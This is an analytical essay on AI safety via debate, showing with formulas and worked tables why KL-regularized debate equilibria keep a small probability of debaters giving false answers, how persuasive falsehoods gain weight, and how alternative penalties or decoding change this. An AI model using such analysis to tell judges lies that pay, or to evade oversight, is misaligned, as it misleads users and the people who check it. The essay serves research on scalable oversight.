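# Why KL-regularized debate equilibria keep some probability of lying

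## Debate, honest equilibria and the KL penalty

Debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot reliably check. Two models argue about a question in front of a weaker judge, and each earns reward for convincing the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a model trained this way would do best by telling the truth, since exposing a false claim would help its opponent win.

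In their version, both debaters see the question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater maximizes its own chance of winning. After training, the system can give just its opening answer, without a debate. A false answer would then reach the user unchallenged, so it matters how often a trained debater opens with one.

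Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with someone asking where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the point where the argument ended, not compare every possible destination. If both debaters always choose the attack that hurts the other most, one short exchange can replace a search through a vast tree of possible arguments. The paper supports this with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a judge limited to polynomial time (computations whose length grows only moderately with the size of the question) could, with perfect debaters, settle any problem in PSPACE (the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time).

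All of this rests on the claim that in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat the claim as empirical, and their own test was small. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and revealed six of its pixels, one at a time, to an image classifier acting as judge. With random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When one program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, the true digit won 88.9% of the time. The experimenters assigned the honest and dishonest roles in advance, so the result shows that honesty had an advantage in that game, but not that training would lead a model to honesty.

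In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) later used full-scale training to teach a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions, with a weaker, frozen model as judge. The solver's reward was the fraction r of the judge's eight votes that it received, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. These rewards sum to one instead of zero, which doesn't change the equilibria.

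### Honesty as an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A pure strategy always takes the same action, while a mixed strategy chooses among actions with fixed probabilities.

Take the question "Is 8,051 a prime number?" and allow two answers. The true one is "not prime", because 83 × 97 = 8,051. A judge who would never find those factors can still check the multiplication, so suppose that the true answer wins 75% of the debates in which the two sides disagree. When both sides give the same answer, each wins half the time. A debater's chance of winning is then:

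| Debater's answer | Opponent says "not prime" | Opponent says "prime" |
|---|---|---|
| "Not prime" (true) | 50% | 75% |
| "Prime" (false) | 25% | 50% |

The true answer does 25 percentage points better in either column, and so also against any mixture of the two. The only equilibrium is therefore for both debaters to say "not prime" every time, which is pure and honest. A debater who said "prime" one time in ten against an honest opponent would win 47.5% of debates instead of 50%. If the judge usually fell for the false answer, the equilibrium would still be pure, but both debaters would give the false answer.

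Games with more than two answers can have mixed equilibria even without a penalty. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which two language models compete to give the response that people prefer. In one example, preferences among three responses run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. A judge with circular preferences could produce a mixture of true and false answers in debate in the same way. The two-answer case is more useful here because its unpenalized equilibrium is entirely honest, so any dishonesty that appears once a penalty is added must come from the penalty.

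More recent work on debate still relies on honesty at equilibrium. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) require that no dishonest answer earn a debater more reward when both sides play their best responses. They add that this must hold for debaters with realistic computing limits, because otherwise a debater might win with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can feasibly locate. They don't expect training to reach the equilibrium exactly, so they ask only for an approximate equilibrium at which the system errs in at most a small fraction of cases.

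### The KL penalty

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often reward the model for its score and charge it for straying from an earlier version of itself. That fixed earlier version is the reference policy ("policy" being the field's word for a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs). The charge is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the new policy π from the reference μ:

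KL(π, μ) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / μ(y) ), summed over all answers y.

Suppose the reference policy says "not prime" 60% of the time and "prime" 40%. A policy with the same probabilities has a divergence of zero. One that says "not prime" 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.9 · log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.4), about 0.23 with natural logarithms. A policy that always says "not prime" has a divergence of log(1/0.6), about 0.51, so the penalty for perfect honesty is positive but finite.

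The divergence has no upper limit, however, when the new policy moves probability onto answers that the reference almost never gives. If the reference answered "prime" once in a million times and the new policy did so half the time, the divergence would be about 6.2, and it would keep growing without limit as the reference's probability shrank towards zero. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) points out that the divergence is also unbounded in a method that tries to maximize it instead of limiting it.

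The order of the two policies matters. With μ and π exchanged, a policy that never gave some answer found in the reference would incur an infinite penalty, and pure honesty would be ruled out at once. But the order written above is the default in GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), and it is the one that Munos and colleagues put into their game. Their payoff to a player using π against an opponent using π′ is

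P(π beats π′) − τ · KL(π, μ) + τ · KL(π′, μ).

The weight τ is called the temperature of the penalty and is unrelated to the sampling temperature that users set when they generate text. The last term adds the opponent's penalty to a player's payoff, which keeps the game constant-sum. Since no player controls the opponent's policy, this term doesn't affect anyone's choice, and each player in effect maximizes its chance of winning minus τ times its own divergence. Munos and colleagues prove that this regularized game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

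The theorem is about preferences between responses, not debate. To apply the payoff to debate, we have to treat the judge's verdict after the argument as a preference between the two opening answers, and hold the debaters' skill at arguing fixed. The theorem alone doesn't justify this step.

Why pay for staying near an old model at all? The usual reason is that the reward is only a stand-in for what developers want. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, explains that a policy which maximizes a learned reward and nothing else may exploit the errors in that reward, and describes the penalty as a limit on how far it can travel while doing so. Munos and colleagues give a related reason: a model of human preferences is often most accurate on responses like those the reference produces. Both reasons apply to a debate judge. In early runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues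 saw their critic win almost every debate by writing at greater length, which the judge wrongly favoured. (They fixed this by limiting the length of critiques.)

Still, the penalty is far from universal. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for mathematical reasoning, drops it on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared a weight of 0.001 with a weight of zero in the second stage of training. The penalty pulled the model back to its reference and scores on a mathematics competition stalled, so the released models were trained with a weight of zero. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omitted the penalty because the reference model would not fit in GPU memory alongside the one in training.

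Other teams, however, ran into problems without the KL penalty. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without it and that a weight as small as 0.0001 prevented this. In *APO* (2025), a model trained without the penalty learned faster at first, then began to lose earlier abilities.

It is unclear how much of this transfers to debate. DAPO's reward checks the final answer against a known solution, which leaves a policy much less to exploit than a persuadable judge does, and debate is meant for questions without known solutions. The success of penalty-free recipes in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that debate training could omit the KL penalty. But it does mean that results about KL-regularized debate apply only if the developer chooses to use the penalty.

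### Why every answer keeps some probability

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The exponential of a finite number is positive, so every token gets a positive probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every answer of finite length also has a positive probability.

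A softmax model therefore has full support over finite token sequences, meaning that it gives every possible answer, true or false, a probability above zero. That probability can be tiny. An answer of twenty tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand, has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ and will almost certainly never be sampled. Computer arithmetic can round such values to zero, and a developer can block chosen tokens, but the mathematical model includes neither effect. If the reference policy is such a model, the total probability of false answers is above zero on any question that has a false answer.

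Sampling rules can remove this property when the model is in use. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 95%. Both rules give the remaining tokens a probability of exactly zero, so any answer that needs one of them becomes impossible. Neither rule changes the probabilities the network computes, and a false answer made of likely tokens can still be sampled.

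### What counts as lying

A model that says 8,051 is prime has given a false answer, but it may have done so in good faith, having looked for factors and missed 83 and 97. If it found the factors, represents "prime" as false and says it anyway because it expects to win, it is doing what most people mean by lying. A debater can also mislead with a true answer. It could say "not prime" and argue that no number whose digits add up to 14 can be prime. That argument is false (59 is prime), but a weak judge might accept it.

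Irving and colleagues encountered all of these. Players in the digit game could not misreport a pixel, but a dishonest player could choose true pixels that fooled the judge. For questions beyond the debaters' knowledge, Irving and colleagues wanted the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend the admission. They also suggested telling judges to punish misleading behaviour that the other debater exposes.

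The equilibrium formulas are much cruder. They count only false answers, because the payoff depends on which answer a debater gives and how often it wins, not on what the model believed. The residual "lying" they predict therefore includes honest mistakes but excludes misleading arguments for true answers. A rule that scores final answers has the same limitation. In the experiment of Kenton and colleagues, the judge was to decide whether the solver's final answer was correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

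If we count false answers, three numbers describe the situation. The judge's margin, m, is the true answer's chance of winning minus the false answer's, against the opponent's equilibrium strategy. For 8,051 it is 0.25. The reference falsehood mass, ρ, is the total probability that the reference gives to false answers, here 0.4. The temperature, τ, is the penalty for each unit of divergence from the reference, measured in probability of winning.

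Suppose τ is 0.1 and the opponent is always honest. A debater who is also always honest wins half the time and incurs a penalty of 0.051, for a net payoff of about 0.449. A debater who copies the reference incurs no penalty but wins only 40% of the time, for a net payoff of 0.400. Debaters can also choose policies that answer falsely only occasionally, which win slightly less often than full honesty but incur a smaller penalty. For full honesty to be an equilibrium, none of these policies can have a higher net payoff.

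## Why the regularized equilibrium is never purely honest

Some of those policies have a higher net payoff, so full honesty is not an equilibrium once the penalty applies. The table shows how a debater does at different rates of lying (answering falsely) on the same question about 8,051, with a reference policy that calls it prime 40% of the time, a temperature of 0.1 and an opponent who is always honest.

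| Rate of lying | Chance of winning | KL penalty | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5000 | 0.0511 | 0.4489 |
| 1% | 0.4975 | 0.0459 | 0.4516 |
| 5.2% | 0.4870 | 0.0328 | 0.4542 |
| 10% | 0.4750 | 0.0226 | 0.4524 |
| 20% | 0.4500 | 0.0092 | 0.4408 |
| 40% (same as the reference) | 0.4000 | 0 | 0.4000 |

A debater that lies in one debate out of a hundred lowers its chance of winning by 0.0025 and its penalty by 0.0052, compared with never lying. The best rate of lying is about 5.2%. Above that, lying more often lowers the chance of winning by more than it lowers the penalty.

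### Why a little lying always pays

The conclusion doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Call the probability of lying ε. When a debater moves a small amount of probability from the true answer to the false one, its chance of winning falls by that amount times the judge's margin, m. This loss is the same however often the debater already lies. The change in the penalty is not. Differentiating the KL formula for two answers gives the rate at which the penalty changes as ε rises:

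τ · log( [ε/(1 − ε)] ÷ [ρ/(1 − ρ)] )

The rate is negative whenever the debater lies less often than the reference, so lying slightly more reduces the penalty. As ε approaches zero, the logarithm falls without limit. As the debater moves away from full honesty, the penalty therefore initially falls infinitely fast, while the chance of winning falls only at the finite rate m, so some small amount of lying must raise the net payoff.

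In the 8,051 example, the loss per unit of lying is always 0.25. The saving per unit is 0.42 for a debater who lies once in a hundred debates and 1.34 for one who lies once in a million. Each tenfold drop in the rate of lying adds 0.23 to the saving. A better judge would raise the loss, but only to another fixed number, which the saving would still exceed at a low enough rate of lying.

The argument requires a temperature above zero, a reference policy that sometimes answers falsely, and a penalty whose slope becomes infinite as an answer's probability approaches zero. The KL penalty has this property, but some other penalties let a debater drop an answer altogether. The argument doesn't require the judge to make mistakes, because even a perfect judge can impose only a finite loss.

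In *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games*, Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024) make a version of this argument for entropy regularization, which rewards a player for spreading its choices over many actions. They observe that the slope of the entropy diverges as any action's probability approaches zero, so the player always gives every action some chance. They welcome this because players who are still learning the payoffs have to keep trying every action.

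*Incentivize without Bonus* (2025) notes that entropy regularization is the special case of the KL penalty with a uniform reference. The argument extends to any reference μ with full support. The KL divergence of π from μ equals the negative entropy of π minus the sum of π(y) · log μ(y) over all answers. Because μ has full support, every log μ(y) is finite, so the sum changes at a finite rate as π changes and can't cancel the infinite slope of the negative entropy.

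A softmax model gives every answer some probability, so it could never be perfectly honest even without the penalty. Without it, though, a debater could always win slightly more by lying less, whether it lies one time in a thousand or one time in a million. The penalty removes this incentive at the equilibrium rate of lying, and a debater that started out more honest than that would gain by lying more.

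### The size of the residue

The best rate of lying is the one at which the penalty saved by a little more lying exactly equals the winning chances lost. There is only one such rate, because the saving shrinks steadily as ε grows while the loss stays the same. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

ε/(1 − ε) = [ρ/(1 − ρ)] · exp(−m/τ).

The left side is the debater's odds of lying, and the bracket on the right is the reference's odds. The penalized debater's odds are the reference's odds scaled down by a factor that depends only on the ratio of the margin to the temperature. For 8,051, the reference's odds are 0.4/0.6, or about 0.667, and the factor is exp(−2.5), or about 0.082. Multiplying them gives odds of 0.055, or a 5.2% probability of lying.

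With more than two answers, the best policy against a given opponent is

π(y) = μ(y) · exp(u(y)/τ) / Z,

where u(y) is the chance of winning with answer y against that opponent and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, give this formula for games in which each player has its own reference policy. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, state the equilibrium version for the preference game of Munos and colleagues. They write it in terms of logits, the scores that a model feeds into softmax: the equilibrium logits are the reference logits plus each response's payoff divided by the temperature. They also assume that the reference has full support, so every response keeps some probability at equilibrium.

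The formula is easy to check. Call the policy it describes π\*. A little algebra shows that the net payoff of any policy π equals

τ · log Z − τ · KL(π, π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π is π\*. So π\* is the only best response, and a debater who plays anything else loses τ times its divergence from π\*. For a perfectly honest debater the divergence is log(1/(1 − ε)), which is close to ε when ε is small. In the 8,051 example the loss is 0.0053, the gap between the first and third rows of the table. The slope at full honesty is infinite, but a debater gains at most about half a percentage point of winning chances by being less than fully honest.

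Regularization also limits how rare any answer can become. A chance of winning lies between 0 and 1, so exp(u(y)/τ) is at least 1 and Z is at most exp(1/τ). Every answer therefore keeps at least exp(−1/τ) of its reference probability. At a temperature of 0.1, training can make an answer at most about 22,000 times rarer than it was in the reference. This floor drops quickly as the temperature falls. The largest possible reduction is a factor of about 485 million at 0.05 and about 2.7 × 10^43 at 0.01.

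So far the debaters' skill at arguing has been fixed, but a developer who used a KL penalty would normally apply it to the arguments as well as to the opening answer. Then u(y) is the best a debater can achieve after opening with y, counting both its chance of winning and the penalty on its own arguments. That value still lies between 0 and 1, because a debater can always argue as the reference would and incur no penalty. The floor therefore still holds, but the margin may not, because the penalty is larger when defending the truth takes unusual arguments.

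### Two symmetric debaters

In an equilibrium, each debater's strategy is a best response to the other's. We can find one using the game from the 8,051 example, except that truth now wins a disagreement with probability 1/2 + m instead of 75%.

The true answer's advantage is then m whatever the opponent does, just as it was 25 percentage points for 8,051, so neither debater needs to predict the other's choice. Both follow the odds formula with the same margin, and that pair of policies is the equilibrium.

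With a reference that lies 20% of the time and a temperature of 0.1, the formula gives:

| Judge's margin (m) | How often truth wins a disagreement | Rate of lying at equilibrium (ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 0.17% |
| 0.40 | 90% | 0.46% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 2.0% |
| 0.05 | 55% | 13% |
| 0 | 50% | 20% |

In the first row the judge never errs, and each debater still lies about once in 600 questions. A margin of 0.5 is the largest possible in this game, because a liar who meets another liar wins half the time. At a margin of zero, lying doesn't reduce a debater's chance of winning, so the debaters lie as often as the reference. If the judge favoured the false answer, they would lie more often than the reference, so the rate of lying can differ greatly between questions.

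The rate of lying depends on m and τ only through their ratio, and it falls exponentially as that ratio grows. With the margin at 0.25, halving the temperature from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the rate from 2.0% to 0.17%. At 0.01 it is about three or four in a trillion. The Skywork team tried a KL weight of 0.001 in its training for mathematics. If the reward ran from 0 to 1, that weight and a margin of 0.25 would put the rate below 10⁻¹⁰⁹, so low that a developer would never observe a lie. The equilibrium is still never purely honest at such temperatures, but this matters in practice only where the margin is not much larger than the temperature or where the reference almost always answers falsely.

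In the second case the word "residue" can mislead, because the remaining probability of lying can be large. Suppose the reference gives the true answer only once in a thousand attempts, so its odds of lying are 999 to 1. With a temperature of 0.1 and a judge who never errs, the formula divides those odds by about 148, and the debaters still lie 87% of the time. Truth becomes the more likely answer only if m exceeds τ · log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), which here is 0.69, larger than m can be. Chen and colleagues describe the same effect as an advantage. They study players who learn from a fixed record of past games, where a learner may overrate an action it has rarely seen. Because the formula multiplies by the reference probability, an action that the reference almost never takes stays rare whatever its estimated value. In debate, the same multiplication keeps the probability of the true answer low when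 the reference seldom gives it.

### When the margin depends on a critic

In the symmetric game, the opponent's behaviour does not affect the margin. That is unrealistic for debates where one side checks the other's work, because a false answer does better when nobody looks for its flaws.

Consider a solver who answers a question and a critic who decides whether to search the answer for flaws. An honest answer wins 75% of the time whether or not the critic searches. A lie wins 35% of the time if the critic searches and 70% if not. The critic wins whenever the solver loses. Honesty strictly dominates lying because it gives the solver a better chance of winning against any critic, so without a penalty the solver is always honest at equilibrium. The critic then wins 25% of the time whether or not it searches, so it can search with any probability.

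Now give both players a KL penalty with a temperature of 0.1. The solver's reference lies 20% of the time and the critic's reference searches half the time. If the critic searches with probability s, the solver's margin is

0.75 − 0.35s − 0.70(1 − s) = 0.05 + 0.35s.

Searching improves the critic's chance of winning by 0.35 if the solver has lied and by nothing if it hasn't, so by 0.35ε on average. Applying the odds formula to each player gives two equations:

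ε/(1 − ε) = 0.25 · exp(−(0.05 + 0.35s)/0.1)

s/(1 − s) = exp(0.35ε/0.1)

Both equations hold when the solver's probability of lying, ε, is about 2.4% and the critic's probability of searching, s, is about 52%. In the first equation, lying falls as searching rises, and in the second, searching rises with lying, so the two curves cross only once. If the critic searched every time, the margin would be 0.40 and the solver would lie only 0.46% of the time, about a fifth as often as it does against the regularized critic.

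Rare lies give the critic little reason to search. At a rate of 2.4%, searching adds only 0.0084 to its chance of winning, which justifies a very small move away from its reference. If lies were more common, the critic would search more and lying would become less attractive, but that pressure fades as the lies become rare. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how the critic behaved before training:

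| How often the reference critic searches | How often the critic searches at equilibrium | Rate of lying at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 10.6% |
| 50% | 52% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.64% |

The critic's own penalty keeps it near its reference. If only the solver had a penalty, the solver would still lie occasionally, by the boundary argument, and any lying makes searching strictly better for an unpenalized critic. The critic would then search every time, and the rate of lying would settle at 0.46%.

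Whatever the critic does, the margin stays between 0.05 and 0.40, so the rate of lying stays between 0.46% and 13%. Dominance therefore limits lying but doesn't eliminate it. This matters for the theory of debate because some of its best guarantees are dominance results. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters on every individual question. Earlier protocols for the same class of problems guaranteed honesty on all but a small fraction of questions, and only under a weaker notion of equilibrium.

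One of their examples shows how a positive margin arises. Alice defends a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it, and she says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least one paper in six. Bob can pick one at random from the two-thirds she cited and have at least a one-in-four chance of catching her. If Alice had cited only 50 papers out of 99, a single error could overturn her claim, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

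Li and colleagues prove dominance for a debate game whose payoffs depend only on winning and losing. Suppose we add a KL penalty to Alice's payoff, and Bob's check catches exactly a quarter of her lies. If the debate ended after one check, Alice would always win when honest and win three-quarters of the time when lying, a margin of 0.25. With a reference policy that lies 20% of the time and a temperature of 0.1, she would lie on 2.0% of questions. Bob can repeat the check enough times to catch a lie almost always. The margin then approaches its maximum of 1, and Alice still lies on about one in 88,000 questions. This assumes that Bob keeps checking, but if his payoff also included a KL penalty, lies that rare would give him almost no incentive to check.

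### Many possible lies

Most questions have more than one false answer, and a model can phrase each answer in many ways. If all phrasings of an answer do equally well with the judge, the equilibrium formula multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor. Their relative frequencies then stay as they were in the reference, so we can treat them as one answer.

Lies that differ in persuasiveness are another matter. The general formula weights each one by exp(u(y)/τ), so small differences in how often lies win become large differences in how often debaters tell them. Take a question on which the reference gives the true answer 80% of the time, one of several crude falsehoods 19% of the time and a persuasive falsehood 1% of the time. Against the opponent's equilibrium play, the crude falsehoods trail the truth by 0.40 and the persuasive one by 0.05. At a temperature of 0.1 the result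 is:

| Answer | Reference | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| True | 80% | 98.8% |
| Crude falsehoods | 19% | 0.43% |
| Persuasive falsehood | 1% | 0.75% |

The persuasive falsehood started out 19 times rarer than the crude ones and ends up nearly twice as common. Its chance of winning is 0.35 higher, which multiplies its probability relative to theirs by exp(3.5), or about 33. It would therefore have overtaken them as long as it started out less than about 33 times rarer.

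This makes the average margin a poor guide to the lying rate. The average margin here, weighted by how often the reference model gives each false answer, is about 0.38. With that margin, the two-answer formula predicts a lying rate of 0.54%, less than half the true total of 1.2%. The margin that gives the correct total is about 0.30, which is lower than the average because the exponential gives far more weight to the lies that nearly win. An experimenter who measured a judge on typical false answers from a reference model would therefore tend to underestimate the lying rate.

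Lowering the temperature makes the debater lie less often, but a larger share of the remaining lies are persuasive ones, which the judge is worst at rejecting. At a temperature of 0.05, the debater lies on about 0.47% of questions, and 98% of those lies are persuasive.

### Uniqueness and earlier results

The boundary argument shows that no equilibrium is purely honest, but not how many equilibria there are. Unpenalized games often have several, as in the critic example, where any amount of searching was compatible with an honest solver. If the penalized game also had several, a developer might hope training would find the most honest one.

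Munos and colleagues prove that the symmetric preference game can't have two different equilibria. For any two candidate pairs of policies, they define a quantity that must be zero if both pairs are equilibria. The terms from winning and losing cancel because one player's gain is the other's loss, which leaves −τ times a sum of KL divergences between the candidates. When τ is above zero, as the proof requires, this quantity is zero only if the candidates are identical. Horwitz and colleagues add that both players use the same policy at the equilibrium.

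The critic example isn't a symmetric game, because the solver and the critic have different options and reference strategies. *NashPG* (2025) covers this case with the result that a regularized two-player zero-sum game has a unique solution for each pair of reference strategies.

Munos and colleagues also give a procedure that converges to the equilibrium. Each step blends the current policy with the reference, then raises the probability of responses that tend to beat the blend. After T steps, the divergence between the equilibrium and the policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). At a temperature of 0.1, reducing that bound to 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps. The bound applies to the final policy, whereas many older methods guarantee convergence only for the average of the policies from all steps. The result assumes that the learner can set each response's probability separately, which a neural network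 cannot do.

Horwitz and colleagues are dissatisfied with an equilibrium based on average payoffs, because a policy that wins on average may still occasionally produce a catastrophic response. They replace the average with measures of risk that count bad outcomes more heavily. The equilibrium has the same form but uses the risk-adjusted payoff. This change could affect how often debaters tell a particular lie, but the lie would keep some probability because the adjusted payoff is still finite.

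Researchers studied games with a KL penalty before applying the idea to language models. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) wanted programs that play both well and like humans. They trained a model to imitate human players, then improved on it with a search algorithm that was penalized for moving away from the imitation model. In Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances and simultaneous moves, a penalty weight of 0.1 gave an agent that predicted human moves about as well as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weight of 0.001, the agent scored higher and predicted human moves better than unpenalized search.

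It is good for those purposes that the reference's habits persist, but in debate those habits include false answers. Economists had studied the same trade-off earlier in control-cost models, where players give up some payoff to make mistakes less often, and in the logit equilibrium, where an action's probability falls exponentially with how much worse it is than the best action. Jacob and colleagues point out that their method leads to the logit equilibrium, a form of quantal response equilibrium, when the reference gives every action the same probability.

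They also prove that in a two-player zero-sum game, their method ends at an approximate equilibrium of the original, unpenalized game. No player could gain more than the penalty weight times log(1/p) by switching strategy, where p is the reference probability of the rarest action. For two debaters with a reference that lies 20% of the time and a penalty weight of 0.1, the limit is 0.16 in winning chances. For a language model, the limit is too loose to show that the residue is harmless. Some answers have a reference probability as low as 10⁻⁶⁰, which puts the limit near 14, and no gain in winning chances can exceed 1.

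But even a tight limit on payoffs would be a weak guarantee of honesty. In the symmetric game with a margin of 0.05, both debaters lie 13% of the time. If one switched to perfect honesty, its chance of winning would rise by only 0.0066, so both are playing almost perfectly by the standard of approximate equilibrium.

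## Whether the residue can be removed, and what removing it costs

A developer could try to remove the residue by dropping the KL penalty, changing the temperature from 0.1, or using a reference that lies less than a fifth of the time. They could also leave training alone and change how the finished system picks its answer. Most of these changes reduce lying on questions where the judge favours the truth. They help much less where the judge favours a falsehood, and some make the lying there far worse.

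### Lowering the temperature

The debater's odds of lying are the reference's odds times exp(−m/τ), so lowering the temperature shrinks the residue exponentially wherever the margin is positive. Where the margin is negative, lying becomes more common instead. With a reference that lies 20% of the time, the rates are:

| Temperature (τ) | m = 0.25 | m = 0.05 | m = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 13% | 40% |
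| 0.05 | 0.17% | 8.4% | 65% |
| 0.02 | 0.0001% | 2.0% | 97% |

In the last column, the judge picks the false answer in 60% of disagreements. The debaters still tell the truth more than half the time at a temperature of 0.1, but almost never at 0.02. At a very low temperature, debaters say whatever the judge prefers, so they are honest only if the judge prefers honesty.

Lowering the temperature τ may also make training take longer. The convergence bound of Munos and colleagues grows with 1/τ², so bringing it down to 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps at τ = 0.1 and about 8 million at τ = 0.01. That is a worst case, and real training may need far fewer steps.

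Periodically resetting the reference to the current policy has the same long-run effect as lowering the temperature. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that the optimum after i rounds is the same as the optimum for a penalty of τ/i.

### Choosing the likelier answer

A model that lies 5.2% of the time need not show users any lies. The developer could have the system work out which answer has the higher probability and always give that one. This removes the lie whenever ε is below one half, which means whenever

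log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) < m/τ.

For 8,051, the left side is −0.41 and the right side is 2.5, so the system would always say "not prime". For the earlier reference policy, which gives the true answer once in a thousand attempts, no judge is good enough at a temperature of 0.1, and the system would always lie.

Lowering the temperature can turn this method from always right to always wrong. For the question with a margin of −0.1 and a reference that lies 20% of the time, the true answer has a probability of 60% at a temperature of 0.1, so the system always gives it. At a temperature of 0.05, the false answer has a probability of 65%, so the system always gives that instead.

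There is also a practical obstacle, which is that language models choose one token at a time and not between whole answers. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step, and the result need not be the most likely answer. Suppose a model asked whether 8,051 is prime begins with "No" 45% of the time and with "It" 55% of the time. After "It", it continues with "is prime" 60% of the time and "is not prime" 40%. The whole outputs then have these probabilities:

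| Output | Probability |
|---|---|
| "No" | 45% |
| "It is prime" | 33% |
| "It is not prime" | 22% |

The true answer has a total probability of 67%, and "No" is the most likely single output. But greedy decoding starts with "It", which has a probability of 55% compared with 45% for "No", and then continues with "is prime".

A developer can get around this by sampling several complete answers, grouping those that mean the same thing and taking a majority vote. If the model lies 5.2% of the time, a vote among three independent samples is wrong about 0.8% of the time. Grouping is easy for yes-or-no questions but hard for long answers that differ in many details. Voting makes errors more common on any question where the model lies more than half the time.

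### Penalties that allow full honesty

The residue exists because the slope of the KL penalty is infinite at full honesty. Suppose the developer instead charges (λ/2) times the squared Euclidean distance between the debater's probabilities and the reference's. With two answers, both probabilities differ from the reference by the same amount, so the penalty is λ(ε − ρ)². In the symmetric game, lying slightly more costs m in winning chances and saves 2λ(ρ − ε) in penalty. Setting the two equal gives

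ε = max(0, ρ − m/(2λ)),

with an upper limit of 1 when the margin is negative. The saving at full honesty is only 2λρ, so pure honesty is an equilibrium once m is at least 2λρ. With ρ at 0.2 and λ at 0.5, that requires a margin of 0.2, or a judge who picks the truth in 70% of disagreements.

Reinforcement learning researchers have used a similar penalty for years. Tsallis entropy is a family of measures, indexed by a number q, of how widely a policy spreads its choices. At q = 1 it is the ordinary Shannon entropy, and a policy rewarded for it gives every action some probability. *Hard Prompts Made Interpretable* (2024) uses q = 2, which gives all but a subset of actions a probability of exactly zero. Rewarding this entropy is equivalent to the squared-distance penalty with a uniform reference. According to *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018), a smaller weight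 on the entropy leaves fewer actions in use. The resulting policy can also outperform the ordinary softmax policy, and its advantage grows with the number of actions. *Generalized Munchausen Reinforcement Learning using Tsallis KL Divergence* (2023) finds that policies tend to drop more actions as q increases.

The chi-squared divergence is half the sum of (π(y) − μ(y))²/μ(y) over all answers. It resembles the squared distance, but dividing by μ(y) makes it expensive to move probability onto answers that the reference rarely gives. With a weight of β and two answers, the equilibrium is

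ε = max(0, ρ − m · ρ(1 − ρ)/β),

again with an upper limit of 1, and pure honesty is possible once m is at least β/(1 − ρ). The next table compares the three penalties, with τ and β at 0.1 and λ at 0.5:

| Margin and reference | KL | Squared distance | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.25, ρ = 20% | 2.0% | 0 | 0 |
| m = 0.05, ρ = 20% | 13% | 15% | 12% |
| m = −0.1, ρ = 20% | 40% | 30% | 36% |
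| m = −0.1, ρ = one in a million | 3 in a million | 10% | 2 in a million |

In the last row, the judge slightly favours a falsehood that the reference almost never produces. A squared-distance penalty barely restrains the debater, because it depends on how much probability moves, not on how unusual the answer is under the reference. The other two penalties keep the falsehood rare. On these numbers, chi-squared looks like the best choice, since it removes the residue when the margin is large enough and still protects against unfamiliar falsehoods.

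Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, developed a training method around the chi-squared penalty. They observe that under this penalty alone, the best policy can give an answer zero probability even if the reference policy does not. Their method infers rewards from the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, and the formula breaks down at zero, so they added a KL term to keep the probability above zero. Every answer then keeps at least about exp(−R/β) of its reference probability, where R is the largest possible reward, much as it does under KL alone.

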